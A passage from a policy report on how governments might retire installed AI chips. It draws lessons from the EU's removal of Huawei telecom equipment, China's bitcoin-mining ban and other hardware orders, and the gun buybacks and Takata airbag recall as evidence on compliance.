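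In July 2024 the German government signed contracts it had negotiated with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators agreed to remove Chinese components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026 and to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the network by the end of 2029, but they could keep the base stations. Strand Consult estimates that about 46,000 German mobile sites, or 58% of the total, still use Huawei's 5G radio equipment. For AI chips, the equivalent would be closer to a retrofit than a replacement. This approach was easier for the operators to accept, but it depends on the new software keeping control of hardware that the government doesn't trust.

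### The European proposal

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would require operators across the EU to remove high-risk suppliers' components from the key parts of mobile networks within 36 months. The 36 months would start when the Commission published its list of suppliers, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Fixed and satellite networks would face the same requirement, with no date yet, and fines could reach 7% of annual turnover, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). Strand Consult expects the law to take effect in 2028. If so, a 36-month deadline would fall in 2031 at the earliest.

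The details are still in dispute. The European Parliament was moving to cut the deadline for removing risky suppliers' equipment to two years, while Spain wanted four (El Español, *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo*, 2026). EU governments have proposed a flexible deadline based on the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). They have also reportedly dropped a plan to label whole countries as risks, for fear of economic retaliation by China, though the EU would keep the power to ban individual companies' equipment (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026).

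All four competing sets of cost figures come from parties with a stake in the outcome. The Commission, which wants the law passed, estimates that removal would cost mobile operators €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years, or €10–13 billion in total. GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026) gives a figure of €30–40 billion. GSMA Intelligence belongs to the mobile operators' trade association, and seven operator groups that would have to pay for the removal commissioned the study and supplied its data.

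The highest figure comes from the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents Chinese companies in Europe and opposes the proposal. Its study with the accounting firm KPMG, *A Huge Cost of “Guardrails”*, estimates losses of €367.8 billion across 18 sectors between 2026 and 2030. TNW's *Chinese chamber of commerce puts a $432bn price tag* treats the figure as the upper end of a self-interested position but considers its order of magnitude plausible.

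Strand Consult thinks the Commission's estimate is about right and may be too high, because operators are already replacing Chinese equipment. By its count, Chinese suppliers' share of EU networks fell from about 45% to 30% in a few years and could be 20–25% when the law takes effect. Strand Consult has advocated removal for more than eight years, and it doesn't name a funder in its note.

| Estimate | Interest | What it covers | Total |
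|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Proposed the law | Mobile networks | €10–13 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence | Paid for by operators that would bear the cost | Mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40 billion, including €16–22 billion for mobile |
| CCCEU | Represents Chinese companies | 18 sectors, including indirect, social and legal losses | €367.8 billion, including €57.4 billion for telecoms |
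| Strand Consult | Long-standing advocate of removal | German 5G radio equipment | €2.5 billion |

Much of the disagreement disappears once the estimates cover the same thing. For mobile networks alone, the operators' figure is roughly one and a half times the Commission's, using the midpoint of each. About two-thirds of the gap between the two totals comes from fixed networks and transport networks (the long-distance links between sites), whose costs the Commission did not estimate. Only 40% of the Chinese chamber's total is for replacing equipment, and the rest covers items such as delayed digitisation, unemployment support and litigation. If the same proportion held for telecoms, replacement would cost about €23 billion, which is less than the operators' estimate.

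The operators' study has weaknesses too. It surveyed companies with 44% of the EU's mobile connections and extended the results to the rest. The upper estimate assumes that every other operator would face the same cost per connection, although 71% of the surveyed operators had launched a network with Chinese equipment in the past ten years, compared with 51% of the others. The lower estimate allows for this difference, but its arithmetic is hard to follow because the appendix sorts 409 million mobile connections outside the survey into groups, while its totals leave only 330 million. However, the study omits the remaining value of scrapped equipment and any disruption to service, which would raise the cost.

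It also leaves out a separate effect on prices. Huawei and ZTE have about a third of the EU market for mobile network equipment, and Ericsson and Nokia have most of the rest. GSMA Intelligence calculates that a ban would let the remaining suppliers charge 24% more for mobile equipment, adding about €8.5 billion to the cost of planned investment in all types of network between 2027 and 2030.

Strand Consult and the operators disagree mainly about timing. GSMA Intelligence counts the full cost of buying and installing new equipment, and appears not to subtract what operators would have spent on upgrades anyway. Strand Consult considers removal cheap when it coincides with an upgrade. Its best example is Denmark, where two of the three national networks relied entirely on Chinese equipment and switched suppliers during modernisation without delaying 5G.

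Both approaches can be right, depending on the deadline. In Germany, for example, Strand Consult estimates Deutsche Telekom's share of the removal cost at €1.1 billion and calls this a manageable one-off. But by Strand Consult's own figures, the company spends only about €300 million a year on radio equipment there. The removal would therefore use up more than three and a half years of that budget, which is longer than the 36 months the Commission proposed. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned in a joint statement that removal could drain the money for 5G and 6G. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily covered their statement sympathetically in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026).

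### How far the likeness to AI chips goes

Telecom equipment and AI chips are most alike in how easily regulators can reach their owners. Regulators already know every licensed telecom operator, and they could reach most of the world's AI computing capacity through a handful of large companies. But they have less power over those companies, because an operator needs its licence and radio spectrum to stay in business, while a company generally needs no licence to run AI chips.

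Chips should be physically easier to remove than telecom equipment. Germany alone has tens of thousands of mobile sites with Huawei equipment, many of them on leased land or rooftops. Large AI clusters are in far fewer buildings, which have staff on site and good road access. Weather, permits and bird nests delayed many of the American carriers, but they would matter much less for chips.

Supply would probably matter more. A carrier has to install new equipment and move its customers across before it can switch off the old, so it can't work faster than its suppliers deliver. Ericsson and Nokia already had suitable products on sale, whereas nobody yet sells an AI chip with strong security features, and the factories that would have to make millions of them are already busy with ordinary ones. A government that wanted AI services to continue during a replacement should expect supply delays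 at least as serious as those in the American programme. A government willing to let the services stop could have the chips switched off much sooner, but the telecom cases don't show how quickly, because no government was prepared to leave customers without a network.

The operators' behaviour is also a poor guide to what AI companies would do. Operators argued about money and deadlines, but most didn't mind giving up Huawei equipment once someone offered them an equivalent. An AI company ordered to give up computing capacity would lose something it needs to compete with other AI companies.

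Chips also pose a different hazard. Huawei equipment worries governments because it is connected to their networks, so disconnecting it removes most of the danger even before anyone destroys it. An AI chip taken out of one data centre is just as useful in another, so a certificate stating that it has left the building would provide very little assurance. By June 2026, most of the American carriers that had finished removing their equipment had provided only that kind of certificate.

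Finally, each of these governments removed the equipment from its own territory on its own timetable, without needing China's agreement. EU governments still gave up part of their plan because of how China might respond. A worldwide retirement of AI chips would need China to take part and remove equipment that its own companies depend on.

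## Has any government forced out installed computing hardware?

China has ordered installed computing hardware out of use three times since 2019. In 2021 it closed the world's largest bitcoin-mining industry in about six weeks. It has also been replacing foreign computers and software in government offices and state companies, and in late 2025 it reportedly told some state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips. Only the mining ban clearly took a large amount of hardware out of service, and much of the evidence for the other two orders comes from unnamed sources.

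### How China closed its bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared ledger and earns new bitcoins. Most of these computers use chips that can do nothing but mine. Miners measure computing power, or hashrate, in guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

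Electricity is miners' main running cost, so they gather where it is cheap. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of China's mining before the ban was in Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia. The government could therefore close most of the industry through four provincial administrations and the companies that supplied the miners' power.

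On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Inner Mongolia published its enforcement measures four days later. On 9 June the authorities told officials in a Xinjiang industrial park to shut the mines there by 2 pm that day, as The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021) reported. Yunnan threatened to cut miners' power on 12 June. On 18 June Sichuan ordered electricity companies to stop supplying mines immediately. The province had already identified 26 suspected mining projects, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021).

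In September, the central government made the ban harder to reverse. It prohibited power companies from supplying miners, cut off public finance for new mines and added the ban on new projects to its assessments of local governments, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The Communist Party also expelled a former official in Jiangxi province, partly for supporting mining companies (Bloomberg, 2021).

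Smaller operations took more work to find, and some were using electricity from government offices and universities despite the state's ban on mining. Zhejiang province screened 4,699 internet addresses suspected of mining and traced 184 of them to 77 public bodies. Inspectors then visited 20 of those bodies, according to CoinDesk's *China’s Zhejiang Busts GPU Mining Operation in Public Facilities* (2021). In neighbouring Jiangsu, about a fifth of some 4,500 suspect addresses belonged to public institutions, Bloomberg reported.

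Other mines posed as cloud-computing or data centres, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In June 2022 Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission told data-centre operators to check their sites for mining, including by customers, and to sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

George and colleagues compared electricity use in the four mining provinces with the rest of China before and after the ban, adjusting for weather and seasonal patterns. They estimate that the ban cut consumption by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, or 0.59% of the national total. That is an average load of about 6.4 gigawatts. At roughly 1 kW per H100-equivalent, this would power more than 6 million H100-equivalents, several times as many as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

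George and colleagues found large falls in Xinjiang, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia but none in Sichuan. They suggest that miners in Sichuan may have connected to small dams outside the main grid, and that the provincial government was slower to enforce the ban.

### Why the Cambridge figures are uncertain

Most accounts of the ban rely on a map of bitcoin mining by the Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its computing power (hashrate) and shares the rewards. Pools can estimate each miner's location from its internet address. A few pools send the centre their total hashrate by country, and the centre assumes that the rest of the network has the same distribution. The centre's description of its method says the participating pools had 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate.

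China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, so some of the later shift abroad might have happened without it. The share fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). It dropped to zero in July and August 2021, returned to 22.3% in September and was 21.1% in January 2022, when the public series ends.

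Neither China's zero share on the map nor its sudden return to a fifth of the world's mining is believable. Miners can hide their location by connecting through a server in another country, and the map then counts their machines there. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), nobody could have found or built hidden sites for that much mining in one month, and it is more likely that many Chinese miners kept working behind foreign addresses during the summer, then switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. The same problem affects the figures for Germany and Ireland, which together had 5% of the world's mining on the map but no known mines of any importance.

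The bitcoin network's total hashrate is much harder to fake, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. It fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, and George and colleagues found that the size of the fall closely matched Cambridge's estimate of China's capacity before the ban. So most of the Chinese machines probably did stop. But Cambridge's August figures imply a worldwide total of about 121 EH/s, more than twice the June low. Some of that recovery may have come from Chinese machines restarting with their location hidden. The United States appeared to gain nearly 17 EH/s between June and August, and part of that could have been in China.

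Routing traffic through a distant server slows a miner's connection and reduces earnings, so Cambridge expects disguised locations to distort its map only moderately in normal times. The distortion should be worst in the months after a ban, when a government most needs to know whether owners have complied. Officials overseeing an AI chip retirement would also have no public network from which to measure worldwide AI computing, so if they lost track of chips, they could not check their count against a global total.

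### Where the machines went

The bitcoin network had almost regained its earlier hashrate by 21 December 2021, less than six months after the low. By January 2022 the United States had 37.8% of the hashrate on Cambridge's map, up from 21.8% in June 2021, and Kazakhstan had 13.2%.

Customs records provide evidence of the shift to America. George and colleagues found that after the ban China's exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose 30% relative to similar electronics, almost entirely because of sales to the United States. American imports of mining machines rose 58% relative to comparable products, and much of the equipment went to states with established mines, such as Texas and Georgia. But the data don't distinguish used machines from new ones. George and colleagues think the increase mainly reflects greater American demand for mining, because imports peaked several months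 after the ban, later than they would expect if Chinese sellers were simply clearing idle stock.

Moving was easier for these miners than it would be for most industries. Many of them already took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year to use cheap hydropower in the rainy season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% between the start of the rainy season and its peak.

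Kazakhstan, another early destination, soon had power shortages. Its government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered mines. By mid-2026, Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Owners had already moved their machines out of one country after a crackdown, and this second crackdown gave them a reason to move them again.

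Whether the ban succeeded depends on its purpose. It substantially cut China's own electricity use, though George and colleagues calculate that higher use in American mining states offset 31% of the saving. The full offset could be larger because their calculation leaves out Kazakhstan and other countries. As a way to reduce the world's bitcoin computing power, the ban failed within months. A government retiring AI chips because it feared what developers might train on them would care about total computing power worldwide.

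George and colleagues also studied a case in which the machines didn't have to move. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using miners on 15 September 2022. Its miners had used GPUs, which can do many kinds of work, and they quickly switched some of these GPUs to mining smaller currencies. George and colleagues estimate that this switching cancelled about 30% of the effect of Ethereum's change. No government was involved, but the result is relevant to AI chips because their owners could also switch them to other work if a rule covered only one use.

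### Covert mining since 2021

Cambridge's series has ended, and the most regular estimates now come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. It combines pool data with information on machine sales and firmware (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*), so its figures aren't directly comparable with Cambridge's. It put China's share at about 14% in late 2025. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15–20%.

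Sales of new machines also suggest that mining in China has grown despite the ban. Canaan, a large manufacturer of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). Miners and suppliers told Reuters that Xinjiang had more electricity than it could send elsewhere, and that some local governments had built too many data centres. China bans running mining machines, but Canaan pointed out that it still permits companies to develop, make and sell them.

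In mid-2026, Philpot estimated China's hashrate at 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the world total. That is probably more than the country had in April 2021, when mining was still legal. The whole network was then below about 200 EH/s, so China's 46% share would have been roughly 90 EH/s. Newer machines make more guesses per unit of electricity, so today's hidden industry may well use fewer machines and less power while doing more computation. AI chips are also improving quickly, so a small group of holdouts who kept upgrading could eventually exceed the capacity that a government had shut down.

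Enforcement has continued, with uneven results. In December 2025 a former Canaan executive said that inspections in Xinjiang had shut down at least 400,000 machines, with about 100 EH/s of computing power. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked the claim against pool data and found that cold weather in the United States had caused much of that week's drop in the network's computing power. The lasting loss in China looked closer to 20 EH/s. Some miners may have switched off while inspectors were nearby and restarted later. According to TheEnergyMag, officials had tolerated remote mines in Xinjiang until some operators boasted about them on social media.

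China's hashrate fell 8% in the year to mid-2026, which Philpot attributes to the inspections. But Bitcoin's price had also halved since October 2025, forcing miners in many countries to switch off old machines, and in the latest quarter China's hashrate fell by less than the world's. In February 2026 eight Chinese authorities issued a new notice on virtual currencies, which *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42* (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes. According to Liao and Xia's Chinese-language commentary, the notice still instructs officials to find and close existing mines, nearly five years after the ban.

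### Foreign computers in government offices

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining left owners with no legal use for their machines in the country. The government also decided to replace the foreign computers in its own offices, but it set a schedule for this because every office had to keep working.

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese Communist Party's Central Office had ordered government offices and public institutions to remove foreign computer equipment and software within three years. They were to replace 30% in 2020, 50% in 2021 and the remaining 20% in 2022, which gave the policy its nickname, 3-5-2. Analysts at the brokerage China Securities estimated that the order would affect 20 to 30 million pieces of hardware. If so, 2021 alone would have required 10 to 15 million replacements. The order was confidential, and the newspaper learned of it from the brokerage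 and from employees of cybersecurity companies whose government clients had described it.

The Chinese government appears never to have published a count of the machines it replaced, so outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate. A later order suggests that much of the work remained. In May 2022, when offices should have been finishing the last fifth of the replacements, Bloomberg reported that the government had given central agencies and state-backed companies two years to replace foreign-branded personal computers, and that central government alone had at least 50 million of them. This order covered more organisations than the first, so it doesn't prove that the first had failed.

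The exceptions to China's 2022 order mattered more than its deadline. Bloomberg's sources expected the order to exempt parts that were hard to replace, such as processors, and some agencies could still get special permits for advanced foreign equipment. An office could therefore comply by buying a Chinese-branded computer with an American Intel processor inside. The government did not publish procurement guidelines steering its agencies away from Intel and AMD processors until December 2023, as the Financial Times reported in March 2024. A similar exemption would defeat the purpose of an order to retire AI chips, because the processor is the part a government would want to control.

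Document 79, a separate order from September 2022, applies to state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2024 that the order requires them to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. The order was so sensitive that officials showed it to executives without letting them make copies. It allows more time than 3-5-2 did, and software can often be replaced without removing the machine it runs on. The deadline has not yet passed and the quarterly reports are secret, so there is no good public evidence of how much software the companies have replaced.

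### Foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres

The order closest to a retirement of AI chips is also the hardest to verify. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that new data-centre projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. According to the sources, regulators had told projects less than 30% complete to remove all installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on projects further along case by case.

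The sources did not name the regulators that issued the order, and it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The two government bodies that Reuters contacted did not respond. The order covered Nvidia's H20 as well as the more powerful H200 and B200, which buyers in China could then get only through smuggling.

The order could have affected many data centres. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for Chinese AI data centres since 2021 and found that most data centres in the country had received some. But the 30% threshold probably spared most of the chips already in place. Builders usually install chips late, after the building, power supply and cooling, so a project less than 30% complete would have few or none to remove. The one affected project that Reuters described had not broken ground. The order may have worked mainly as a ban on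 purchases.

Nvidia put its share of China's AI chip market at zero in 2025, down from 95% in 2022. That share counts only current sales, and chips sold in earlier years can keep running, so the drop doesn't show that installed hardware was forced out either.

News reports from 2026 mostly cover what China is building. In June, China was reported to have drafted a five-year plan for a national network that would run on 80% domestic technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). In July, the AI developer Z.ai reportedly completed a 1-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips (Hsiao, 2026, *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center*). It remains unknown how many existing sites had to remove foreign chips, and whether the owners of any removed chips stored them, resold them or installed them in privately funded data centres.

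It is also doubtful that China could replace all its foreign chips soon. Reuters noted that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment had limited the output of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warned that limited production could also delay the national network, projected for 2028. The Z.ai site suggests that Chinese suppliers can equip at least one very large data centre, but the 80% target leaves room for foreign technology even in a new network built around domestic products. The draft plan gives no sign that the case-by-case treatment of older projects has become stricter or looser.

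### Power, money and possession

China acted fastest where it had least to lose. It considered bitcoin mining a waste of electricity, so it could cut the power without arranging a substitute. It gave government offices years to replace their computers, with exceptions for parts that Chinese companies couldn't yet match. For AI data centres, it reportedly concentrated on projects that had barely started. A government would find AI chips in working data centres much harder to give up than bitcoin machines, so the mining ban is better evidence of how quickly officials can switch off large sites than of how willing they would be to do so.

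Control over electricity and funding also depended on local officials, who didn't always share Beijing's priorities. Provinces benefit from selling surplus power, and local governments from renting out empty data centres. Threats to officials' careers helped close the big mines in 2021 but evidently did not remove these incentives.

The displaced machines restarted abroad because China had cut off their power but had not seized them. Owners could legally sell or export machines that were worthless to them at home, and a machine could earn as much bitcoin anywhere with electricity and an internet connection. The ban also made moving more attractive, because bitcoin's software makes the puzzle easier when many machines leave the network, so each remaining machine earns more.

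Owners of AI chips would have a similar incentive to move them abroad, since a large shutdown in one country should raise the price of computing elsewhere. To keep the chips from leaving, a government would need to hold them or control its borders before it cut the power. Even then, the work might move. George and colleagues point out that AI data centres may be less mobile than mines, but that cloud companies can send computing jobs to facilities in other countries without moving the chips.

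## How many owners comply when the equipment is scattered?

China could close its large bitcoin mines by cutting off their electricity, but a small cluster of AI chips uses no more power than an ordinary business. A government trying to retire small clusters would depend largely on owners coming forward, as it does when it bans a type of gun or orders a car recall. Australia and New Zealand each bought back newly banned guns in a year or less, and Canada is still trying after six years. These governments counted the guns they collected, but none knew how many banned guns owners had kept.

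### Australia, 1996–97

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, and to pay owners who gave them up. In most states the buyback ran from October 1996 to September 1997. Owners surrendered about 640,000 guns and received about A$304 million, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). The federal government spent about another A$57 million running the scheme. Compensation averaged about A$475 per gun and administration about A$90.

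A working group set the prices, using magazine advertisements, importers' recommended prices and advice from retailers. All the states used the same list, so owners had no reason to take their guns to another state for a better price. In a survey by a shooters' association, about two-thirds of the members who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they received.

The payments also led owners to hand in weapons that the government had not planned to buy, including machine guns and grenade launchers that had been illegal for years. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, and a dealer in Tasmania claimed about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. Parliament had to pass a second law to cover such payments. A chip buyback would probably attract broken chips, spare boards and obsolete models, so it would need rules for them from the start.

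Officials roughly estimated that Australia's ban covered 1.5 million guns, but they considered the figure too unreliable to use as a target. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) report estimates of compliance between 40% and 80%. Police in Tasmania put compliance there at 90%, but it may have been only 50% in New South Wales and Queensland, where the gun lobby was stronger.

Victoria already had a register, which listed 220,000 guns of the banned types. Owners there handed in about 210,000 guns during the buyback, but a fifth of those, about 42,000, were unregistered. That leaves about 168,000 registered guns, or 76% of the list, although Reuter and Mouzos give the rate as about 70%. Some of the registered guns that were not handed in may have belonged to farmers, who could legally keep certain types.

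### New Zealand, 2019

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms in April 2019, a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The government bought back the banned guns from 20 June to 20 December. The accounting firm KPMG listed market prices from just before the attacks, and the police paid 95%, 70% or 25% of the list price, depending on the gun's condition. Assessors rated 58% of the guns as new or nearly new, which qualified them for the 95% rate. In a survey at collection events, 78% of owners thought their payment was fair, but the survey excluded owners who didn't attend.

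The police made it easy to take part. They held 605 collection events around the country, each typically staffed by at least 16 police employees and nine contractors. A machine bent each gun in three places on the spot, and the police tracked the pieces until a contractor shredded them. Owners could also pay an approved gunsmith to permanently modify a gun to make it legal, with a subsidy of up to NZ$300. This option started three months late because the police first had to find and approve qualified gunsmiths.

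By February 2020 owners had surrendered or modified 61,332 guns, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). The police expected compensation to reach about NZ$120 million. They had budgeted NZ$18 million for administration but expected to spend up to NZ$35 million, or about NZ$570 per gun. That estimate left out the time of ordinary officers who helped at events.

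The police had records of only one type of banned gun, military-style semi-automatics, whose owners had needed a special endorsement on their licences. The records listed 15,037 of these guns. By late February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009 (67%), and the police were processing another 4,211, including guns that owners had applied to keep. Together these made up 95% of the guns listed.

### How the assumed total changes the result

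The table divides each country's surrender figure by different estimates of how many guns the ban covered.

| Guns covered | Surrendered or modified | Assumed total | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, lowest estimate | 61,332 | 54,910 | 112% |
| New Zealand, middle estimate | 61,332 | 172,525 | 36% |
| New Zealand, highest estimate | 61,332 | 240,000 | 26% |
| Australia, total implied by 80% compliance | 643,726 | 805,000 | 80% |
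| Australia, officials' estimate | 643,726 | 1,500,000 | 43% |

Owners in New Zealand surrendered more banned guns than the lowest estimate of how many existed, so that estimate must have been too low. If the police had relied on it, they could have declared the job finished. If the highest estimate was right, owners still had nearly 180,000 banned guns.

Most of the uncertainty came from the share of the national stock that the ban covered, which the police put at 5% to 20%. Import records didn't distinguish banned guns from legal ones, and an owner could turn some legal guns into banned ones by adding a large magazine. The size of the national stock was uncertain too. The police's highest estimate of banned guns assumed a stock of 1.2 million guns of all types, but *Estimation of Civilian-Held Firearms in New Zealand* (Okur, 2025) puts the stock at 1.58 million for 2024. Imports since 2019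 explain part of the difference.

In 2022 New Zealand Police reported that they had stopped trying to improve the estimate. They were instead preparing a register of all legally held guns, which they expected to complete in 2028.

Small AI clusters would cause similar problems. A government that collected 600,000 H100-equivalents from small owners would have 60% compliance if those owners had originally owned a million, but only 30% if they had owned two million.

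### Canada's unfinished buyback

Canada has banned about 2,500 types of firearm since May 2020. Owners who wanted compensation had to declare their guns by the end of March 2026 and then make an appointment to hand them in. *Federal 'assault style' gun buy-back program makes MB debut* (Walker, 2026) describes a collection in a Manitoba police car park where owners could stay in their cars.

Few owners took part, despite the convenience and the money. They had declared about 51,000 guns a few days before the deadline, according to *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (Wilson, 2026), a post by a gun owners' group that opposes the ban. The group complained that the government's figure for the guns it would pay for had varied between 136,000 and 155,000, which would make the share declared 33% to 38%. If owners had more banned guns than that, the share was lower. *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (Blacklock's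 Reporter, 2026) put the share surrendered at 41% in October, but this is close to the share declared and may include guns not yet handed in.

Owners had good reasons to wait. The government had extended its amnesty several times, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the original ban. The amnesty was due to end on 30 October but now lasts until 90 days after the court rules. The ruling is not expected before mid-2027, according to the Government of Yukon's *Yukon Government reminds Yukoners federal firearms amnesty extends beyond October 30* (2026). Gun owners' groups had already urged owners who had declared guns to withdraw, and they later told their members they could safely ignore the October date.

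The compensation may end before the amnesty does. In late October the public safety minister confirmed that the buyback was nearly over (Dhaliwal, 2026, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*). An owner who waits could therefore lose the payment, but could keep the gun if the court overturns the ban.

Several provincial and territorial governments opposed the programme. Alberta and Saskatchewan passed their own firearms laws to resist it, arguing that it punished law-abiding owners. Yukon, the Northwest Territories and Nunavut asked for an exemption or another arrangement suited to northern life. Some police forces, including the Ontario Provincial Police, declined to collect the guns, and the federal government sent its own mobile teams. Many owners didn't believe that they or people like them contributed much to gun crime, so they saw little public benefit in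 complying.

### Australia after the Bondi attack

Australia announced another national buyback after the attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, but this time the states did not act together. By December 2026, only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined. The rest had set up similar schemes of their own or ruled out a buyback. Cost may be one reason. The federal government paid for the 1996 scheme but is sharing the cost of this one with the states, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026).

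New South Wales now limits most licence holders to four guns and has tightened the rules on some types. Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026) reported that the changes affect up to 274,000 guns and about 50,000 licence holders. The buyback pays owners a fixed A$450 to A$1,000 for most guns.

In the first month, November 2026, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together these are about 4% of the guns affected. It is too early to call this a failure, especially since payments of up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns don't start until early 2027, which gives their owners good reason to wait.

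*None of them* (Perez, 2026) reports that the state's police minister believes none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime. In a chip buyback too, low-risk owners would probably come forward first, and anyone planning a forbidden training run would come last. A limit on the number of guns per person also lets owners choose which ones to give up, and most will presumably keep their favourites. Under a similar limit on chips, owners would hand in their slowest ones, so the limit should apply to computing capacity rather than the number of chips.

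### The Takata recall

Car owners had much less reason to refuse a new airbag. Inflators made by Takata could deteriorate in heat and humidity, then explode in a crash and spray the driver with metal. The explosions killed more than two dozen people in the United States. Carmakers there recalled about 67 million inflators and replaced them for free.

Even so, the work took many years. Honda began the first recalls in 2008, and the campaign became nationwide in the mid-2010s. By autumn 2017 carmakers had replaced fewer than half of the 46 million inflators then under recall. By the end of 2018 they had replaced about two-thirds of 50 million, leaving 16.7 million. Millions of cars remained unrepaired in the mid-2020s. In August 2024 Ford and Mazda told the owners of more than 450,000 of them to stop driving them until they were repaired.

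Shortages of replacement parts caused some of the early delay. After that, the main difficulty was reaching owners. Older cars had often been resold several times, and many owners ignored or never received the recall letters. The recall's independent monitor found that repeated, personal contact by text message, telephone and home visits worked better than letters alone. Carmakers also offered repairs at home and free loan cars.

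Progress was greatest with the most dangerous cars. Some Honda and Acura models from 2001 to 2003 had airbag inflators that ruptured in up to half of laboratory tests. About 313,000 of these cars were unrepaired in mid-2016, but only about 8,200 in early 2023. Scrapping accounts for part of the fall, since the cars were about 20 years old by then.

Australia went further and made its recall compulsory in 2018, with a deadline at the end of 2020. Several states could refuse or cancel the registration of an unrepaired car. By the deadline, carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for more than 99% of roughly three million vehicles. The American and Australian figures aren't strictly comparable, but the threat of losing their car's registration probably prompted some owners to act who had ignored the offer of a free repair.

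### What raised compliance

Registration has the strongest evidence of improving compliance. New Zealand accounted for 95% of the guns on its list, and the police could telephone each owner. Registered owners may already be more law-abiding, so the list may not explain all of the compliance. Registration also doesn't guarantee compliance, since owners in Victoria didn't hand in about a quarter of the listed guns.

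Fair payment seems necessary for owners to surrender equipment willingly, but it is clearly not enough, because Canada offered compensation too. Australia in 1996 and New Zealand aimed to pay roughly market value, so their results don't show how much a premium would increase compliance. A ban also makes an offer more attractive by removing the legal resale market. This would work for AI chips only if owners couldn't sell them abroad, where retiring chips might raise prices.

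The evidence on penalties is weaker. New South Wales set a maximum of 14 years in prison for possessing a banned gun. But in a study of 284 people convicted there of the lesser offence of having a gun without a licence, only 11 went to prison, and most paid fines, which averaged A$439. Licensed owners may have worried more about losing their licences.

Amnesties helped bring in equipment that owners held illegally. About 9% of the guns that New Zealand collected came in without compensation. A four-month amnesty in New South Wales in 2001 brought in only 5,772 guns but led to 72,000 new registrations, so an amnesty can improve a government's records even when owners keep their equipment. Repeatedly extending an amnesty, as Canada did, encourages owners to wait.

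Making equipment easy to hand in helps most when owners are willing but busy, like the car owners in the Takata recall. In Canada, people who hoped to keep their guns couldn't be persuaded by drive-through collections. Political agreement may have mattered more than convenience. New Zealand's parliament passed its ban almost unanimously, and all the Australian governments backed the 1996 scheme, so owners had little reason to expect a reversal.

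### Large and small owners of AI chips

Cloud companies would be the easiest owners to reach. They have asset records, employ lawyers and can't easily hide a large data centre. A government could send inspectors to every major site. The companies' compliance would depend on negotiations and legal orders, as it did with telecom operators.

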